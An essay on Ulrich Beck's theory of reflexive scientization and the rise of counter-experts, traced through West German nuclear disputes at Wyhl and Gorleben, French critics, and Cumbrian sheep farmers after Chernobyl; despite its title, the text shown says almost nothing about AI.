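# Reflexive scientization and the split between experts, counter-experts and the lay public, from nuclear power to AI

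## Beck's prediction about science and its own products

In 1986 the German sociologist Ulrich Beck used the term "reflexive scientization" to describe a change in scientists' work and public standing. In the earlier period of "primary scientization", scientists studied nature and traditional ways of life, and the public mostly accepted their conclusions. In the reflexive period, a growing part of scientific work deals with the effects of earlier scientific work, such as pesticide residues in food or waste from nuclear reactors. Beck expected scientists to contradict one another in public over these effects, and critics to bring in counter-experts, people who use scientific training or methods to dispute the official or industrial experts. He also expected lay people, those without recognized expertise in the matter, to stop deferring to experts. Beck drew his examples from chemicals and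 nuclear power, but scientists now also disagree in public about the dangers of artificial intelligence.

### The risk society

Beck (1944–2015) studied sociology in Munich, taught at Münster and Bamberg, and then returned to Munich for the rest of his life, according to the Times Higher Education obituary *Ulrich Beck, 1944-2015* (2015). From 1981 to 1988 he also directed a national research center on the uses of social science, according to LMU Munich's *Personal Data*. What clients do with research became a theme of his best-known book, *Risk Society* (Beck, 1992), whose German original sold some 60,000 copies in five years. In it he argued that the rich industrial countries were turning into risk societies, whose main conflicts concern dangers that their own industry and science produce. People in industrial society had quarreled over the distribution of wealth, and in a risk society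 they also quarrel over who has to live with which hazards and who may decide what counts as a hazard. He thought that West Germany had entered this transition by the early 1970s at the latest but had not yet completed it.

People in a medieval city could smell much of what threatened them, but radioactivity and traces of pesticide escape the senses, cross borders, and may do harm only in the next generation. A worker who loses a job knows it without a laboratory, whereas someone whose tea contains the insecticide DDT needs one to discover this and to learn at what dose it does damage. Beck draws the political conclusion that whether there is a danger at all, and for whom, depends on knowledge that other people produce. In his account, scientists therefore help to cause the danger, supply the means of detecting it, and offer the remedies.

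Beck put little systematic evidence behind these claims. In the preface he calls the book "projective social theory" and admits that it has no methodological safeguards. He compares himself to an observer in the early nineteenth century trying to make out the industrial age while feudal society still obscures it. In the chapter on science he argues from examples and from the way institutions work, without surveys of scientists or the public, so his statements are best read as conjectures about a tendency.

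### Doubt inside, dogma outside

Chapter 7, "Science beyond Truth and Enlightenment?", begins with the older arrangement, which in Beck's view lasted into the first half of the twentieth century. Scientists then had a great advantage because the problems they worked on, such as diseases and poor harvests, had existed before science took them up. When patients died or crops failed, people blamed untamed nature or old custom and saw scientists as working on the remedy.

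He does not think that these scientists made fewer mistakes than the healers and farmers they displaced. He sees the history of science as largely a history of errors, with explanations that contradict one another from one period or school to the next. Scientists differed in how they organized the handling of errors. Colleagues found and corrected them within the discipline, so outsiders saw the results but seldom the quarrels behind them. Even a visible failure could help the profession, because its members could say that the field was not yet developed enough and ask for the means to develop it further.

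Scientists thus questioned their findings among themselves but presented them to everyone else as dogma. Beck explains this economically. Ministries, firms and patients pay for knowledge, and hardly anyone pays for a refuted hypothesis or a specialist's second thoughts. A profession that competes with other professions and with folk remedies has to sound certain to earn its living, and the earnings then pay for basic research, where its members can admit doubt. Doubt and dogma support each other in this way, but the combination is unstable because scientists' own rules invite people to test their claims, whereas a church can reject a question as blasphemous. A toxicologist who refuses to look at contrary measurements breaks the rules that give toxicologists their authority.

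### When scientists study what other scientists made

The old arrangement lasts as long as scientists mostly study things they did not make. It breaks down when they study the products of science, such as insecticides. The chemists who developed an insecticide regard it as a success, but then researchers from other disciplines find it in mothers' milk or even, as Beck notes of DDT, in Antarctic penguins. These researchers owe the chemists no loyalty, can attack their methods in technical detail, and may be competing with them for money. Lay people who objected to a factory had been angry but powerless. Now trained rivals, who may hold the chemists' discipline in contempt, can make the objection for them, and the chemists can no longer settle the matter among themselves.

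Beck used "reflexive" for something that happens whether or not anyone thinks about it, though the word can suggest that scientists have become more thoughtful about their work. In a later book with the sociologists Anthony Giddens and Scott Lash, he wrote that the word implies first of all self-confrontation, not reflection. 公法评论's *Reflexive Modernisation and Late Modernity*, an unsigned review on a Chinese public-law website, quotes the passage together with his remark that risk society "is not an option", because industrial countries slide into it through processes that continue regardless of their own effects. Lash uses the word somewhat differently in the same book, writing of modernity taking itself as an object of reflection. In Beck's sense, the process can start when residues of a chemical turn up in someone else's samples, even if the chemists who made it have not changed their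 minds about it.

Industrialists and engineers used to plead that nobody could have foreseen a side effect. Beck also argues that this excuse no longer works in this phase. Although calculating what will actually happen becomes harder as technologies grow more complex, estimating what could happen becomes easier, because whole branches of research now study side effects, and their warnings are available to anyone who decides to go ahead.

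Beck does not expect scientists to welcome this. Professions guard their subjects and their funding, and he predicts that their rivalries will keep them from recognizing a danger until outsiders force them to, as public concern grows into criticism and perhaps into a social movement. Strong interests also oppose any admission of error. If toxicologists concede that they set the limit for a common pesticide too high, they condemn food in shops everywhere, and a correction that would be routine in a journal becomes an economic and political disaster. The greater the possible harm, the more pressure the responsible experts face to appear infallible.

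Beck's argument is stronger than the historical evidence he offers for it. To show how badly experts misjudged nuclear danger, he quotes an official West German leaflet from 1959 that advised citizens to take cover from an atomic explosion in a ditch or behind a heavy table. The leaflet shows what the government told citizens, but it is poor evidence of what physicists believed, and some physicists had warned of nuclear war long before 1959.

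### Why success makes science more necessary and less sufficient

The chapter's best-known claim is that success, not failure, has dethroned the sciences. Beck calls this the demonopolization of science. Scientific findings become more and more necessary for establishing publicly what is true, but less and less sufficient. A danger such as dioxin shows how both can be true.

The dioxin TCDD forms in the manufacture of some herbicides and wood preservatives and in the burning of waste. It is invisible, so a community that fears it has no case without chemists to detect it and toxicologists to determine its effects, but their findings do not end the dispute. In animal tests, guinea pigs were ten to twenty times more sensitive to TCDD than mice and three to five thousand times more sensitive than hamsters. The tests cannot settle which of these animals, if any, humans resemble. Officials who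 need a legal limit fill the gap with a "safety factor", which they choose and could have set differently. Their limit also covers one substance at a time, while people take in many together. Each of these points gives opponents a respectable scientific ground for rejecting the limit as too strict or too lax.

Beck traces this condition to the success of science by two routes, the first of which is philosophical. Scientists had always applied systematic doubt to what they studied, and in the twentieth century philosophers and historians applied it to science itself. Karl Popper held that a theory is scientific if observations could refute it. Imre Lakatos, Thomas Kuhn and others then pointed out that when an experiment contradicts a theory, researchers still have to decide whether to reject the theory or doubt the experiment. By the time Paul Feyerabend summed up scientific method as "anything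 goes", little remained of the idea that a fixed procedure guarantees truth. This route probably explains less than Beck suggests. He concedes that working scientists were indifferent to the debate, and few lay people are likely to have lost faith in experts because of it.

The other route starts with the growth of the sciences and does not depend on philosophers. As the sciences grow, they divide into specialties that produce more findings than anyone can survey. Many of these findings do not openly contradict each other but answer different questions under different conditions, and no rule exists for combining them. The reputation of an institute or a journal is no longer a reliable guide when reputable institutes support different sides. Anyone who has to act on the findings, whether a minister or a patient, must select and combine them, and so takes part in deciding what counts as known.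 According to Beck, users become more dependent on scientific arguments in general and more independent of any single finding.

If Beck is right, doing more research, the usual remedy for a loss of authority, will disappoint its advocates because new findings also provide material for new objections. His account is most open to challenge here, because research does sometimes settle a dispute. Studies of smoking and lung cancer converged over several decades even though cigarette makers paid to create doubt. In Chapter 7, Beck writes a good deal about how findings multiply but very little about how they come to agree.

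Beck also overstates the point elsewhere, most of all where he declares science incapable of truth. A few chapters earlier, he reports as fact that death rates rise significantly when sulfur dioxide in the air exceeds 300 micrograms per cubic meter. He also complains that officials ignore such figures, which would make no sense if he thought them worthless. His claim is stronger when it concerns scientists' authority. Even when their measurements are sound, scientists can lose the power to settle public disputes with them.

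### Questions that the technical experts do not answer

In Beck's account, lay people do more than choose among experts. He distinguishes scientific rationality, the calculations of technical specialists, from social rationality, the questions and standards that affected people bring to a danger. His main illustration was reactor safety. Specialists estimated the probability of an accident. Opponents of nuclear power cared more about what the worst accident would do, and they thought even a very small probability was too large if a single event could ruin a country for generations. They also asked about the spread of nuclear weapons, human error, and binding people not yet born to the care of the waste. The safety studies did not cover these matters, so both sides could be competent and still argue for years without answering each other's questions.

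Beck writes that experts tend to see the public as first-semester engineering students who will agree once they have learned the technical details. He thinks this is wrong because any statement that a risk is acceptable assumes something about what people are willing to accept. That assumption is factual, so when the people concerned refuse the risk, the experts have made a factual mistake and have no grounds for calling the refusal irrational.

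Beck's second example was the use of averages. In 1985 a German council of environmental experts reported that the population's exposure to lead was "not dangerous on average", though the same report mentioned dangerous concentrations in some children who lived near industrial plants. Beck replied that if one man eats two apples and another eats none, they have eaten one each on average. Specialists also decide how much proof to demand. They damage their reputations if they raise a false alarm, but families may fall ill while waiting for certainty. At the time, German authorities generally expected victims to trace an illness to a particular polluter, which is nearly impossible where many chimneys pollute the same air. Japanese judges had begun to accept a statistical correlation between pollution levels and disease, and ordered companies to pay.

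Beck sometimes takes this argument too far. It supports the view that lay people are entitled to judge what is acceptable, how harm falls on different groups, and how much proof to ask for before acting. It doesn't show that they have special insight into the probability of an accident, which a frightened public can badly misjudge. Beck blurs this distinction when he writes that risks and perceptions of risks are one and the same.

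### The environmental movement

Beck's fullest example of criticism and science growing together is the environmental movement. Conservation societies had existed since the beginning of industrialization, but they had limited aims, such as protecting a wood or a species, and their opponents could dismiss them as enemies of progress. Beck argues that this changed when the damage became obvious and scientists offered explanations that didn't depend on the old love of unspoiled countryside. In the United States, most of these explanations came from biologists. He names Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* of 1962, which sold 100,000 copies in three months, and Barry Commoner's *Science and Survival*. Both described in ordinary language what industrial products were doing to living systems.

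Activists took up these arguments, and the target of their protest changed. They had protested against visible offenses, such as an oil spill or a filthy river, and against a culprit they could name. Now they protested against the way industry as a whole works, and increasingly against threats that no lay person could detect. To show that such a threat existed, they needed theories, usually expensive measuring instruments, and people able to use both. Beck even says that the themes of protest had become largely independent of the lay people who protested. He quotes the sociologist Peter Weingart, who saw the activists with their muesli and natural-fiber bags as forerunners of a more thorough scientific control of nature, because their demands rested on the latest ecology and computer simulation.

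Beck argues that a risk does not exist for courts, doctors or regulators until scientists recognize it, however much people complain. Critics must therefore use the same methods as the experts they criticize. To get a hearing, they must also weaken the official experts' certainty, but each success weakens their own claims too. If nobody can finally prove a cause, an opponent may ask why anyone should believe in this danger rather than another. Beck describes the typical activist as both critical of science and credulous about it, and he suspects that this awkward position explains much of the bitterness in attacks on science. Brian Wynne, a British sociologist who co-wrote the introduction to the English edition, gives more weight than Beck does to what lay people know without laboratory research.

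The example fits part of Beck's theory badly. He says that the scientific study of risks lags behind social criticism everywhere, yet by his own account American biologists raised the alarm and the movement followed. These claims are consistent only if discovering a danger is separate from getting it recognized. Carson, a trained biologist, discovered and publicized a danger. Beck's claim about outside pressure may still hold for getting chemical firms and government departments to accept that the danger was real and act on it.

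### Freed lay people and armed interests

Beck welcomes one side of this development and fears the other, and he traces both to the same cause. When people no longer feel bound to obey scientific findings, they escape the tutelage of experts, and more of them can judge scientific claims. He cites the sociologists Wolfgang Bonß and Heinz Hartmann, who saw the old distance between experts and lay people shrinking and giving way to competition among different experts. His own indicator is the increase in medical malpractice lawsuits, but he gives no figures, and changes in the law or in insurers' habits could also produce more lawsuits.

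Clients who can pay can choose among many findings, and Beck compares the sciences to "self-service shops for financially well endowed customers in need of arguments". A government can decide a program in advance by its choice of advisers. Clients also learn from experts' quarrels that a competent objection to the method is usually enough to stop an unwelcome result. Beck calls the consequence the feudalization of science, in which groups of scientists gather around sponsors, causes and political interests, somewhat as vassals gathered around lords.

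This can happen without anyone lying, because several hypotheses can usually meet a discipline's standards, and researchers must choose which variables to include and how far back to follow a chain of causes. A study of heart disease may examine drugs or stress at work, and either study can be impeccable. If a sponsor's preference guides the choice, it shapes the study's design, and a reviewer who checks only the execution will not find it. Ideologues benefit too. Beck observes that anyone with a couple of methodological objections ready can discredit almost any inconvenient finding. He foresaw people mixing astrology or occultism with real scientific results and remaining unmoved by scientific refutation because they had already learned how scientists refute each other.

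Criticism of science and industry can create more work for both. Engineers and natural scientists turned complaints about pollution into new tasks, such as working out which doses are tolerable, and industry found new markets in dealing with the damage. In Beck's example, toxic waste from chemical plants leaks from dumps into the groundwater, and the chemical industry then sells additives to purify the drinking water. If the additives make people ill, there are medicines, which have side effects of their own. Each step creates work for some specialty but leaves the original cause in place.

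Beck devoted the last part of the chapter to the better outcome he hoped for. Scientists could look for causes instead of treating symptoms, and some could specialize in the connections between fields, which the existing division of labor neglects. Governments could prefer technologies that allow mistakes to be corrected. He wanted crop rotation studied as seriously as pesticides, and thought nuclear power a bad choice because its waste commits people for longer than anyone can be sure their words will be understood. This is a program, not a forecast, and Beck conceded that he had illustrated its possibility more than proved it.

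### Six predictions

Sympathetic colleagues also asked Beck whether the change he described had really taken place. The French sociologist Bruno Latour, in *Is Re-modernization Occurring*, proposed an empirical test because he suspected that modern societies had always been like this and only the interpretation had changed. By then Beck had started on the empirical work he had earlier done without. Beck and Lau (2005), in *Theorie und Empirie reflexiver Modernisierung*, describe a research center on reflexive modernization, in which four universities in the Munich area had worked together since July 1999 with funding from the German Research Foundation.

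Beck's theory is hard to test as it stands. If people cite experts, this shows their dependence on science, and if they ignore experts, it shows their independence, so either behavior fits the theory. Six narrower claims in *Risk Society* can be tested if each is paired with an observation that would count against it, but Beck did not specify any such observations.

1. Experts split in public. Scientists have always disagreed, so disagreement by itself proves nothing. The prediction is that they will disagree before voters and clients, and that the quarrel will often run between disciplines, because members of one study what members of another have made. It fails where scientists know of a serious danger from a technology, settle their differences in journals and committees, and then address the public with one voice.

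2. Critics argue by scientific means and depend on them. Opponents of a technology will cite studies, pay for measurements and recruit scientists, and they will get nowhere without this help. A movement that won official recognition of an invisible danger by moral or religious appeal alone, or on the strength of experience that no scientist had confirmed, would be a counterexample.

3. Politicians and firms choose among experts, and scientists gather around sponsors. The halves of this claim can fail separately. Officials might follow advisers whom they did not select, even when the advice hurts them. Scientists might take positions that bear no relation to who pays them or which cause they serve. Where there is such a relation, it does not follow that money changed anyone's mind, since sponsors also seek out scientists who already agree with them.

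4. Lay people stop deferring, and they ask questions that experts do not answer. Public opinion that moves with official expert opinion would speak against the first part. If people's objections disappeared once they had learned the technical facts, the second part would be wrong, and the officials who see the public as beginners in engineering would be right.

5. Recognition of a danger comes to scientists from outside. Recognition means that official bodies and the leading people in a field treat the danger as real and act on it. An insider may well discover it first, as Carson's case shows. The prediction is wrong if the specialists who build a technology persuade governments and their own colleagues of its dangers before there is any public pressure to do so.

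6. Criticism makes science grow. Objections to a technology turn into research fields, posts, budgets and new products. The contrary observation would be a technology whose critics succeeded in shrinking the science around it, so that governments and firms cut the research and no new specialty arose to study the hazards. Growth in the study of hazards alone, while work on the technology itself contracted, would bear out only part of what Beck expected.

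## Nuclear power in West Germany and the first professional counter-experts

Beck's main illustration of the gap between experts' calculations and lay people's questions was the dispute over nuclear power, which had divided West Germany since the early 1970s. Opponents recruited scientists, some of whom founded institutes that checked official safety assessments professionally. By the early 1980s, experts were contradicting each other in public, protesters were relying on scientists' help, and lay people were raising questions that reactor engineers did not answer. Three of Beck's six predictions describe these developments, so the dispute is not an independent test of them. But it does show how counter-experts worked, and it continued for decades after Beck published his book in 1986.

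### The occupation at Wyhl

In 1973 the government of Baden-Württemberg wanted a nuclear power station at Wyhl, a village of about 3,000 people on the Upper Rhine. Officials held a public hearing there in July. Walter Mossmann, a songwriter who opposed the plant, described it in an account translated in German History in Documents and Images' *Environmentalists Protest the Construction of a Nuclear Power Plant in Wyhl (1975)*. The expert witnesses all declared the plant harmless, and the audience laughed. Mossmann recalled that scientists had expected the wind to blow steam east when the French planned a plant across the river, and west when the Germans planned one at nearby Breisach. He added that the state's premier and its economics minister sat on the board of the utility behind the project. On the second day most of the audience walked out.

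According to Mossmann, who was a partisan, people at Wyhl doubted the experts because they thought they knew who was paying them. That reason has little to do with the two causes of distrust that Beck stressed, the philosophy of science and the growth of specialties.

When construction began in February 1975, local people occupied the site. Police removed them, but many thousands of people took it back within days, and the occupation lasted for months. Wine growers camped beside left-wing students from the cities. In Dialogue Earth's *How Germany learned to hate nuclear power*, the protest researcher Dieter Rucht explains that politicians could not dismiss the occupiers as agitators because many voted for the governing Christian Democrats.

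The conflict then moved to the courts, where technical arguments counted for more. One issue was whether the steel vessel around the reactor core could burst. The applicants thought this too improbable for the design to have to allow for it. Judges in Freiburg disagreed in 1977 and demanded an additional shield, which stopped the project. A higher court reversed their judgment in 1982, but the plant was never built.

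### How a counter-expert worked

At the Wyhl trial the opponents' lawyers faced a mass of experts who advised the government and the industry, and they concluded that the movement needed scientists of its own. The Öko-Institut (2017) gives this as the reason for its founding in its anniversary history. Twenty-seven people set up the institute on 5 November 1977 at a conference of a Protestant academy in Baden, among them lawyers, scientists, environmental activists and church representatives. They declared that they could no longer leave research to industry and the state. Members' contributions paid for the first staff, and volunteers did much of the work. Eckard Rehbinder, a professor of environmental law, recalls in the Oeko-Institut's *The 1960s and 1970s* (2017) that the campaigners thought the state's experts were biased while "pretending to proclaim an objective truth". (The institute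 uses the spelling Oeko-Institut in English.)

A second institute came out of the University of Heidelberg, where a student group on environmental protection wrote a report on radiation for the Wyhl case. Official experts estimated the dose to a neighbor of the plant by following radioactive substances from the chimney to the soil, into crops and then into people, multiplying by a factor at each step. The group argued that these calculations were wrong in key areas, including the transfer from soil to plants. Measured values for that step vary widely with the soil and the crop, so anyone making the calculation has to choose one. A factor ten times higher gives a dose ten times higher from that food, which can lift an estimate above the legal limit even if both sides agree about the physics. According to ifeu, the institute that the group's members founded in 1977, clashes with the university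 over the report drove them to work independently.

Accident calculations were open to similar criticism. Engineers multiplied the probability of an initial fault, such as a broken pipe, by the probability that each safety system would then fail. If two systems each fail once in 1,000 attempts, and the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million. But if a fire or a maintenance error disables both at once in one case out of 10,000, the combined failure is a hundred times more likely. Critics in the United States and West Germany attacked the assumption of independence and the treatment of human error. They could do this by reading the official study closely, without a reactor or a laboratory.

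The government soon paid for such work. In 1980 the federal research ministry commissioned the Öko-Institut to determine the "residual risk" of light-water reactors, the most common commercial type. Three years later the institute delivered a 2,500-page report in three volumes.

### The hearing on Gorleben

The largest confrontation concerned Gorleben, a village in Lower Saxony near the East German border. In 1977 a company set up by the electric utilities applied to build a center there to store spent reactor fuel and reprocess it by separating out the plutonium and uranium for reuse. A federal institute applied to bury the waste in a salt dome below. Two federal advisory commissions judged the center feasible, but the state's premier, Ernst Albrecht, also wanted to hear from skeptics.

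Helmut Hirsch, an Austrian physicist, told a German parliamentary inquiry that landowners from the region had nominated 20 foreign scientists and proposed him to coordinate them (Bundestag, 2011). He had favored nuclear power until his work on an information campaign for the Austrian government made him doubt it. Gordon Thompson, who chaired the scientists' subgroup on accidents, writes in *Present Relevance of the Gorleben Hearing* (2003) that the state paid the scientists and gave them a secretariat.

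The hearing opened in Hanover on 28 March 1979 and lasted six days. The 20 foreigners and five German skeptics debated 37 "counter-critics", whom the state had chosen partly on the applicants' suggestions. Lawyers took no part, and Albrecht attended throughout. On the opening day, a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. Opponents of the Gorleben project held a large demonstration that spring.

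Albrecht announced his decision on 16 May, and *The Story of the Gorleben International Review* contains an English translation. The two sides were close on radiation from normal operation. About 25 in every 10,000 West Germans died of cancer each year. The plant would raise this figure for the local population to 25.01 by the official method and to 25.06 by the critics' highest values. The critics' highest estimate of the added risk was six times the official one, but Albrecht could call both small.

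The critics had more effect when they asked what would happen if cooling failed in the plant's stores, which would hold more than 95 percent of its radioactive material. Albrecht refused to license the design unless the fuel store could stay cool without machinery or reliable staff. He also demanded a plan for moving dangerous material underground in wartime. Thompson credits the hearing with this decision and with Germany's later use of thick dry casks for spent fuel. He took part in the hearing and had an interest in its success, but the fuller German text in *Rede-Gegenrede* (1979), the edition of the proceedings published by the nuclear industry association Deutsches Atomforum, supports him on a related point. Albrecht told the state parliament he had learned from the hearing that spent fuel could safely be stored for decades, which made reprocessing less urgent.

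Albrecht still considered the center feasible in principle. He advised the federal government to drop reprocessing because large parts of the population remained unconvinced, and he thought the views of those directly affected carried particular weight on a question of health. Beck made much the same argument seven years later. Yet in the same speech Albrecht attributed the passion of the protest to people's fear of death. The Öko-Institut credits the outcome to the hearing, the demonstration and the Harrisburg accident, and nobody can say how much the scientists would have achieved without the demonstration and the accident.

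The critics had almost no influence on plans for nuclear waste. They had recommended examining at least four sites and listed possible weaknesses at Gorleben, including the rock that covers the salt. Albrecht excluded the Gorleben salt dome from the hearing, and the federal authorities then explored no other site. Alois Ziegler, who had handled the matter in the research ministry, told the inquiry in 2011 that the decision not to pursue other sites was political. In 2020 the federal company in charge of a new search ruled out Gorleben on geological grounds, partly because of the covering rock.

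### Critics on the commission

The Bundestag voted for an inquiry into nuclear policy on 29 March 1979, the day after the hearing opened. The commission had seven members of parliament and eight experts whom the parties had nominated. The experts included Günter Altner, a co-founder of the Öko-Institut, and the physicist Dieter von Ehrenstein, as well as Adolf Birkhofer, a leading specialist in reactor safety, and Wolf Häfele, a champion of the fast breeder, a reactor that produces more fuel than it uses. The commission's report is the *Bericht der Enquete-Kommission „Zukünftige Kernenergie-Politik“* (1980).

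The chairman, Reinhard Ueberhorst, asked each side for a concession. Supporters had to help design an energy supply without nuclear power, and opponents had to name technical criteria that, if met, would make nuclear power acceptable to them. The members agreed on criteria for judging energy systems and on a description of four possible paths for the next 50 years. They disagreed on reactor safety, waste and the breeder, on which the report records majority and dissenting votes. Members of a successor commission split again over the breeder at Kalkar and made separate recommendations in the Bundestag's *Zwischenbericht und Empfehlungen der Enquete-Kommission „Zukünftige Kernenergie-Politik“* (1982).

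Renn, Albrecht-Lohmar and colleagues (1986) took up the unanswered questions in *Sozialverträglichkeit unterschiedlicher Energiesysteme*, which examined how far each of the four energy paths would conflict with the values of different social groups. They worked at the Jülich nuclear research center, which had been founded to develop reactors and was now also studying why people objected to them.

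### What scientists' quarrels do to politics

Dorothy Nelkin, an American sociologist of science, had studied such disputes before the Gorleben hearing. In a 1975 article she compared plans for a nuclear power station on Cayuga Lake in New York State with plans for a new runway at Boston's airport. In both cases the developers hired experts to justify their plans, and the opponents then found experts of their own. Nelkin concluded that opponents need not produce equally strong evidence, because open disagreement is enough to weaken the experts' influence and turn attention to the political choice. People accepted technical advice less because it was good than because it supported what they already wanted. Gorleben fits this only in part, because Albrecht favored nuclear power but accepted the critics' point about the stores, a considerable setback for the industry.

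In a 1983 article, Peter Weingart, the sociologist whom Beck quoted on environmental activists, described society becoming more scientific and science more political at the same time. In 1999 he described the resulting paradox. Governments and their opponents compete for experts, which draws scientists into questions where knowledge is still uncertain. The experts then contradict each other and lose authority, yet politicians keep consulting them because a party without scientific support would lose the argument. The Bundestag, for example, responded to the nuclear dispute with a commission that included experts from both sides.

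Christoph Lau, who later worked with Beck, argues in *Social Conflicts about the Definition of Risks* (1992) that scientific knowledge is the main weapon in a dispute over risk. In a wage dispute, by comparison, workers can strike, and both sides can count the result in money. The parties to a risk dispute fight over how the risk is defined, because the definition influences who counts as endangered, who is to blame, and who pays. A party that uses a scientific argument is partly committed to it, which limits how freely it can pick its evidence.

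Lau also describes tactics that closely fit Albrecht's speech. One is to compare an industrial danger with a natural one, as Albrecht did when he compared the plant's maximum of 10 millirem a year with 110 from natural sources. Another is to present the danger as something to accept for the sake of a common good. Albrecht did this when he said that reprocessing and breeders would reduce the country's dependence on foreign energy. Lau thought that such tactics often fail once people suspect human causes everywhere. He argued from examples and drew on Beck and Weingart, so his agreement with them is not independent evidence.

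### France: critics as partners

French scientists organized even earlier, according to Topçu's *From Resistance to Co-Management* (2022), which draws on 51 interviews, archives and observation of activist groups. In 1974 the French government announced a program of 170 reactors by 2000, which a small circle of officials and engineers had drawn up. The next year scientists and trade unionists founded GSIEN, an association that combed official reports for safety problems. The state utility and the atomic energy commission mostly refused to debate GSIEN's members in public, to avoid treating them as legitimate opponents. The West German state, by contrast, ran a "citizens' dialogue" in the 1970s that explicitly included critics, according to IZT's *Bürgerdialog Kernenergie*. *The Atom Besieged* (1981), Nelkin and Michael Pollak's comparison of the two countries, found that German judges were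 far more willing than French judges to examine the technical case against a reactor.

French officials later changed their approach, giving some critics government posts and seats on local information commissions in the 1980s. After the Chernobyl accident of 1986, citizens founded two laboratories to measure radioactivity. In the late 1990s officials invited the laboratories' experts to help investigate a suspected excess of childhood leukemia near the reprocessing plant at La Hague, but left out a local group of angry mothers. The investigators could not show a cause because there was too little data, and some of the officials later admitted to Topçu that they had known this beforehand. In the 2000s state and industry experts went further and enlisted activist groups in projects that taught people to live on contaminated land. Some activists accused the participants of selling out.

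Topçu argues that this scientific turn gave the critics credibility but also constrained them. They had to calibrate their instruments against the official ones and discuss particular leaks, and for some years they nearly stopped calling for an end to nuclear power. She thinks counter-experts achieve most when radical protest continues alongside their work. The German case fits this view, since a mass movement backed the scientists at Gorleben. Beck expected critics to depend on science, but he said less about how officials could use that dependence to contain them.

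### From accusers to advisers

German counter-experts also began working with the state. By the 1990s the Öko-Institut was advising ministries and companies, and by its own account it no longer acted only as an accuser. In late 1996 Michael Sailer, its head of reactor safety, publicly criticized the blockades of nuclear waste transports as counterproductive. The dispute with the anti-nuclear movement spread into the institute, and members left, according to the institute's *The 1990s*. Sailer chaired the federal Reactor Safety Commission from 2002 to 2006, and Hirsch became an adviser to the Austrian government.

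In these years the government agreed with the utilities to phase out nuclear power, but in 2010 Chancellor Angela Merkel extended the reactors' operating lives. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011, she halted the oldest reactors within days and then appointed an ethics commission on energy supply. Its 17 members included bishops, industrialists, the risk researcher Ortwin Renn from the Jülich study, and Beck. The Reactor Safety Commission reported in May that German plants were better protected against flooding and power cuts than Fukushima had been. The ethics commission nevertheless recommended phasing out nuclear power within ten years. Its members reasoned that the danger from German reactors had not changed, but that a disaster in a technically advanced country had shaken confidence in the experts' estimates of that danger.

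This was a victory for the questions Beck had defended in 1986, but it is weak evidence for his theory, because he helped to write the recommendation and Merkel had begun to reverse her policy before she chose her advisers. Parliament passed the exit law that summer, and the last three reactors shut down on 15 April 2023. Beck had expected criticism to make science grow, and in Germany it did lead to new institutes, commissions and a long search for a waste site, while the industry the critics had set out to stop closed.

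## Cumbrian sheep farmers after Chernobyl and the knowledge of lay people

Opponents of the nuclear plants at Wyhl and Gorleben were heard largely because some scientists took their side. The sheep farmers of Cumbria, in north-west England, had few such allies when fallout from the Chernobyl accident reached their hills in 1986. They knew things about their land and animals that the government's scientists needed, and many of them distrusted those scientists even though hardly any expert openly disagreed at the time. *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (Wynne, 1992) reports long interviews with these farmers. Wynne later used the case to argue against Beck's account of why people doubt experts.

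### Three weeks

Thunderstorms in May 1986 washed radioactive caesium out of the Chernobyl cloud onto upland Britain. Scientists and politicians at first dismissed the effects as negligible. On 20 June the agriculture minister suddenly banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in several areas, including part of Cumbria. Scientists expected the caesium in lambs to fall below the official limit within three weeks, a delay farmers could accept because hardly any hill lambs are ready for sale before late August. But after three weeks the government extended the ban indefinitely. Officials soon reduced the Cumbrian area from about 500 farms to 150, but these were still under restriction when Wynne published his article six years later.

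Scientists predicted that lambs would eat contaminated grass once and then graze on clean new growth. They based this on observations of alkaline clay, which binds caesium chemically, so that roots cannot take it up once rain has washed it into the ground. But the Cumbrian hills have acid, peaty soil, in which caesium stays mobile. Roots drew it up into the new grass, and the sheep kept eating contaminated grass. Scientists had studied how peat erodes and how deep substances sink into it, but not whether it binds caesium, and they needed about two years to find their mistake.

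Some ecologists later told Wynne that they had known about the peat and warned the government, but that its advisers thought mainly in terms of physics and ignored them. Wynne left open whether this was true. If it was, the disciplines did disagree, as Beck expected, but out of public view.

### What the farmers knew

Hill farmers must sell their lambs in late summer and autumn because the valleys have little grass. Scientists advised them to keep the lambs longer on valley pasture, which was cleaner than the fell tops, until their caesium levels dropped. One farmer said the valley would be "reduced to a desert in days". The damage would also affect the next year's breeding. Farmers normally sell the first fat lambs to leave more grass for the others, and they could not make officials understand this.

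The government did allow hill farmers to sell contaminated lambs that carried a mark, on condition that nobody slaughtered the animals until their caesium levels had dropped. The price of marked lambs collapsed. Lowland farmers bought them cheaply, kept them until they were clean, and sold them at a large profit. Hill farmers who followed the scientists' advice to wait found that the caesium did not fall and that they had missed the deadline for compensation. The scientists had been wrong about the soil and had not considered how the lamb trade works, and these farmers lost money as a result.

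The clearest test of the farmers' knowledge was an experiment with bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium. Scientists spread different amounts on plots of fell, fenced sheep into each plot, and compared them with sheep on untreated land. The farmers objected that the sheep were used to roaming open hills and would lose condition behind fences, which would ruin the comparison. The scientists went ahead but later quietly abandoned the trial for the reason the farmers had given.

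Farmers also watched the radiation tests. One recalled a day when 13 or 14 of his sheep failed the test, and the inspector repeated it until only three failed. The farmer explained that the inspector had to hold the counter against the animal's backside, and that sheep jump about. After seeing this, he found it hard to believe official statements that mentioned no uncertainty.

### Sellafield

The 150 farms lay in a crescent close to Sellafield, a large complex for reprocessing spent nuclear fuel. In 1957, when the site was called Windscale, a reactor there burned for days and spread iodine and caesium over much the same hills. Nearby farmers had to pour away their milk for several weeks, and the authorities kept much about the fire secret. When Wynne asked farmers why they doubted that the caesium came from Chernobyl, many began talking about the fire. At first he thought they were not answering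 his question, but he then realized that the fire was their answer, because they saw no reason to believe people who had misled them before.

The farmers had other reasons for suspicion. Vegetation measurements showed more caesium near Sellafield than estimates based on rainfall did. When farmers asked for readings taken on the fell tops before 1986, officials sent them figures from after the accident and then figures from the coastal plain. The farmers concluded that the authorities either were hiding the data or had never collected it.

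Scientists answered by pointing to the ratio of caesium-137 to caesium-134. Caesium-137 has a half-life of about 30 years and caesium-134 of about two, so the ratio rises as the material ages. It was about two to one in fresh Chernobyl fallout and about ten to one in typical Sellafield material. The scientists compared the Chernobyl ratio to a fingerprint. But fresh caesium can lie on top of old caesium. If half of the caesium-137 in a sample came from Chernobyl and half from a source so old that its caesium-134 had vanished, the ratio would be about four to one. Officials later admitted that only about half of the caesium came from Chernobyl, and attributed the rest to other sources, including weapons tests and the 1957 fire. The farmers were right that some of it was older, but Wynne gives no figure for Sellafield's share.

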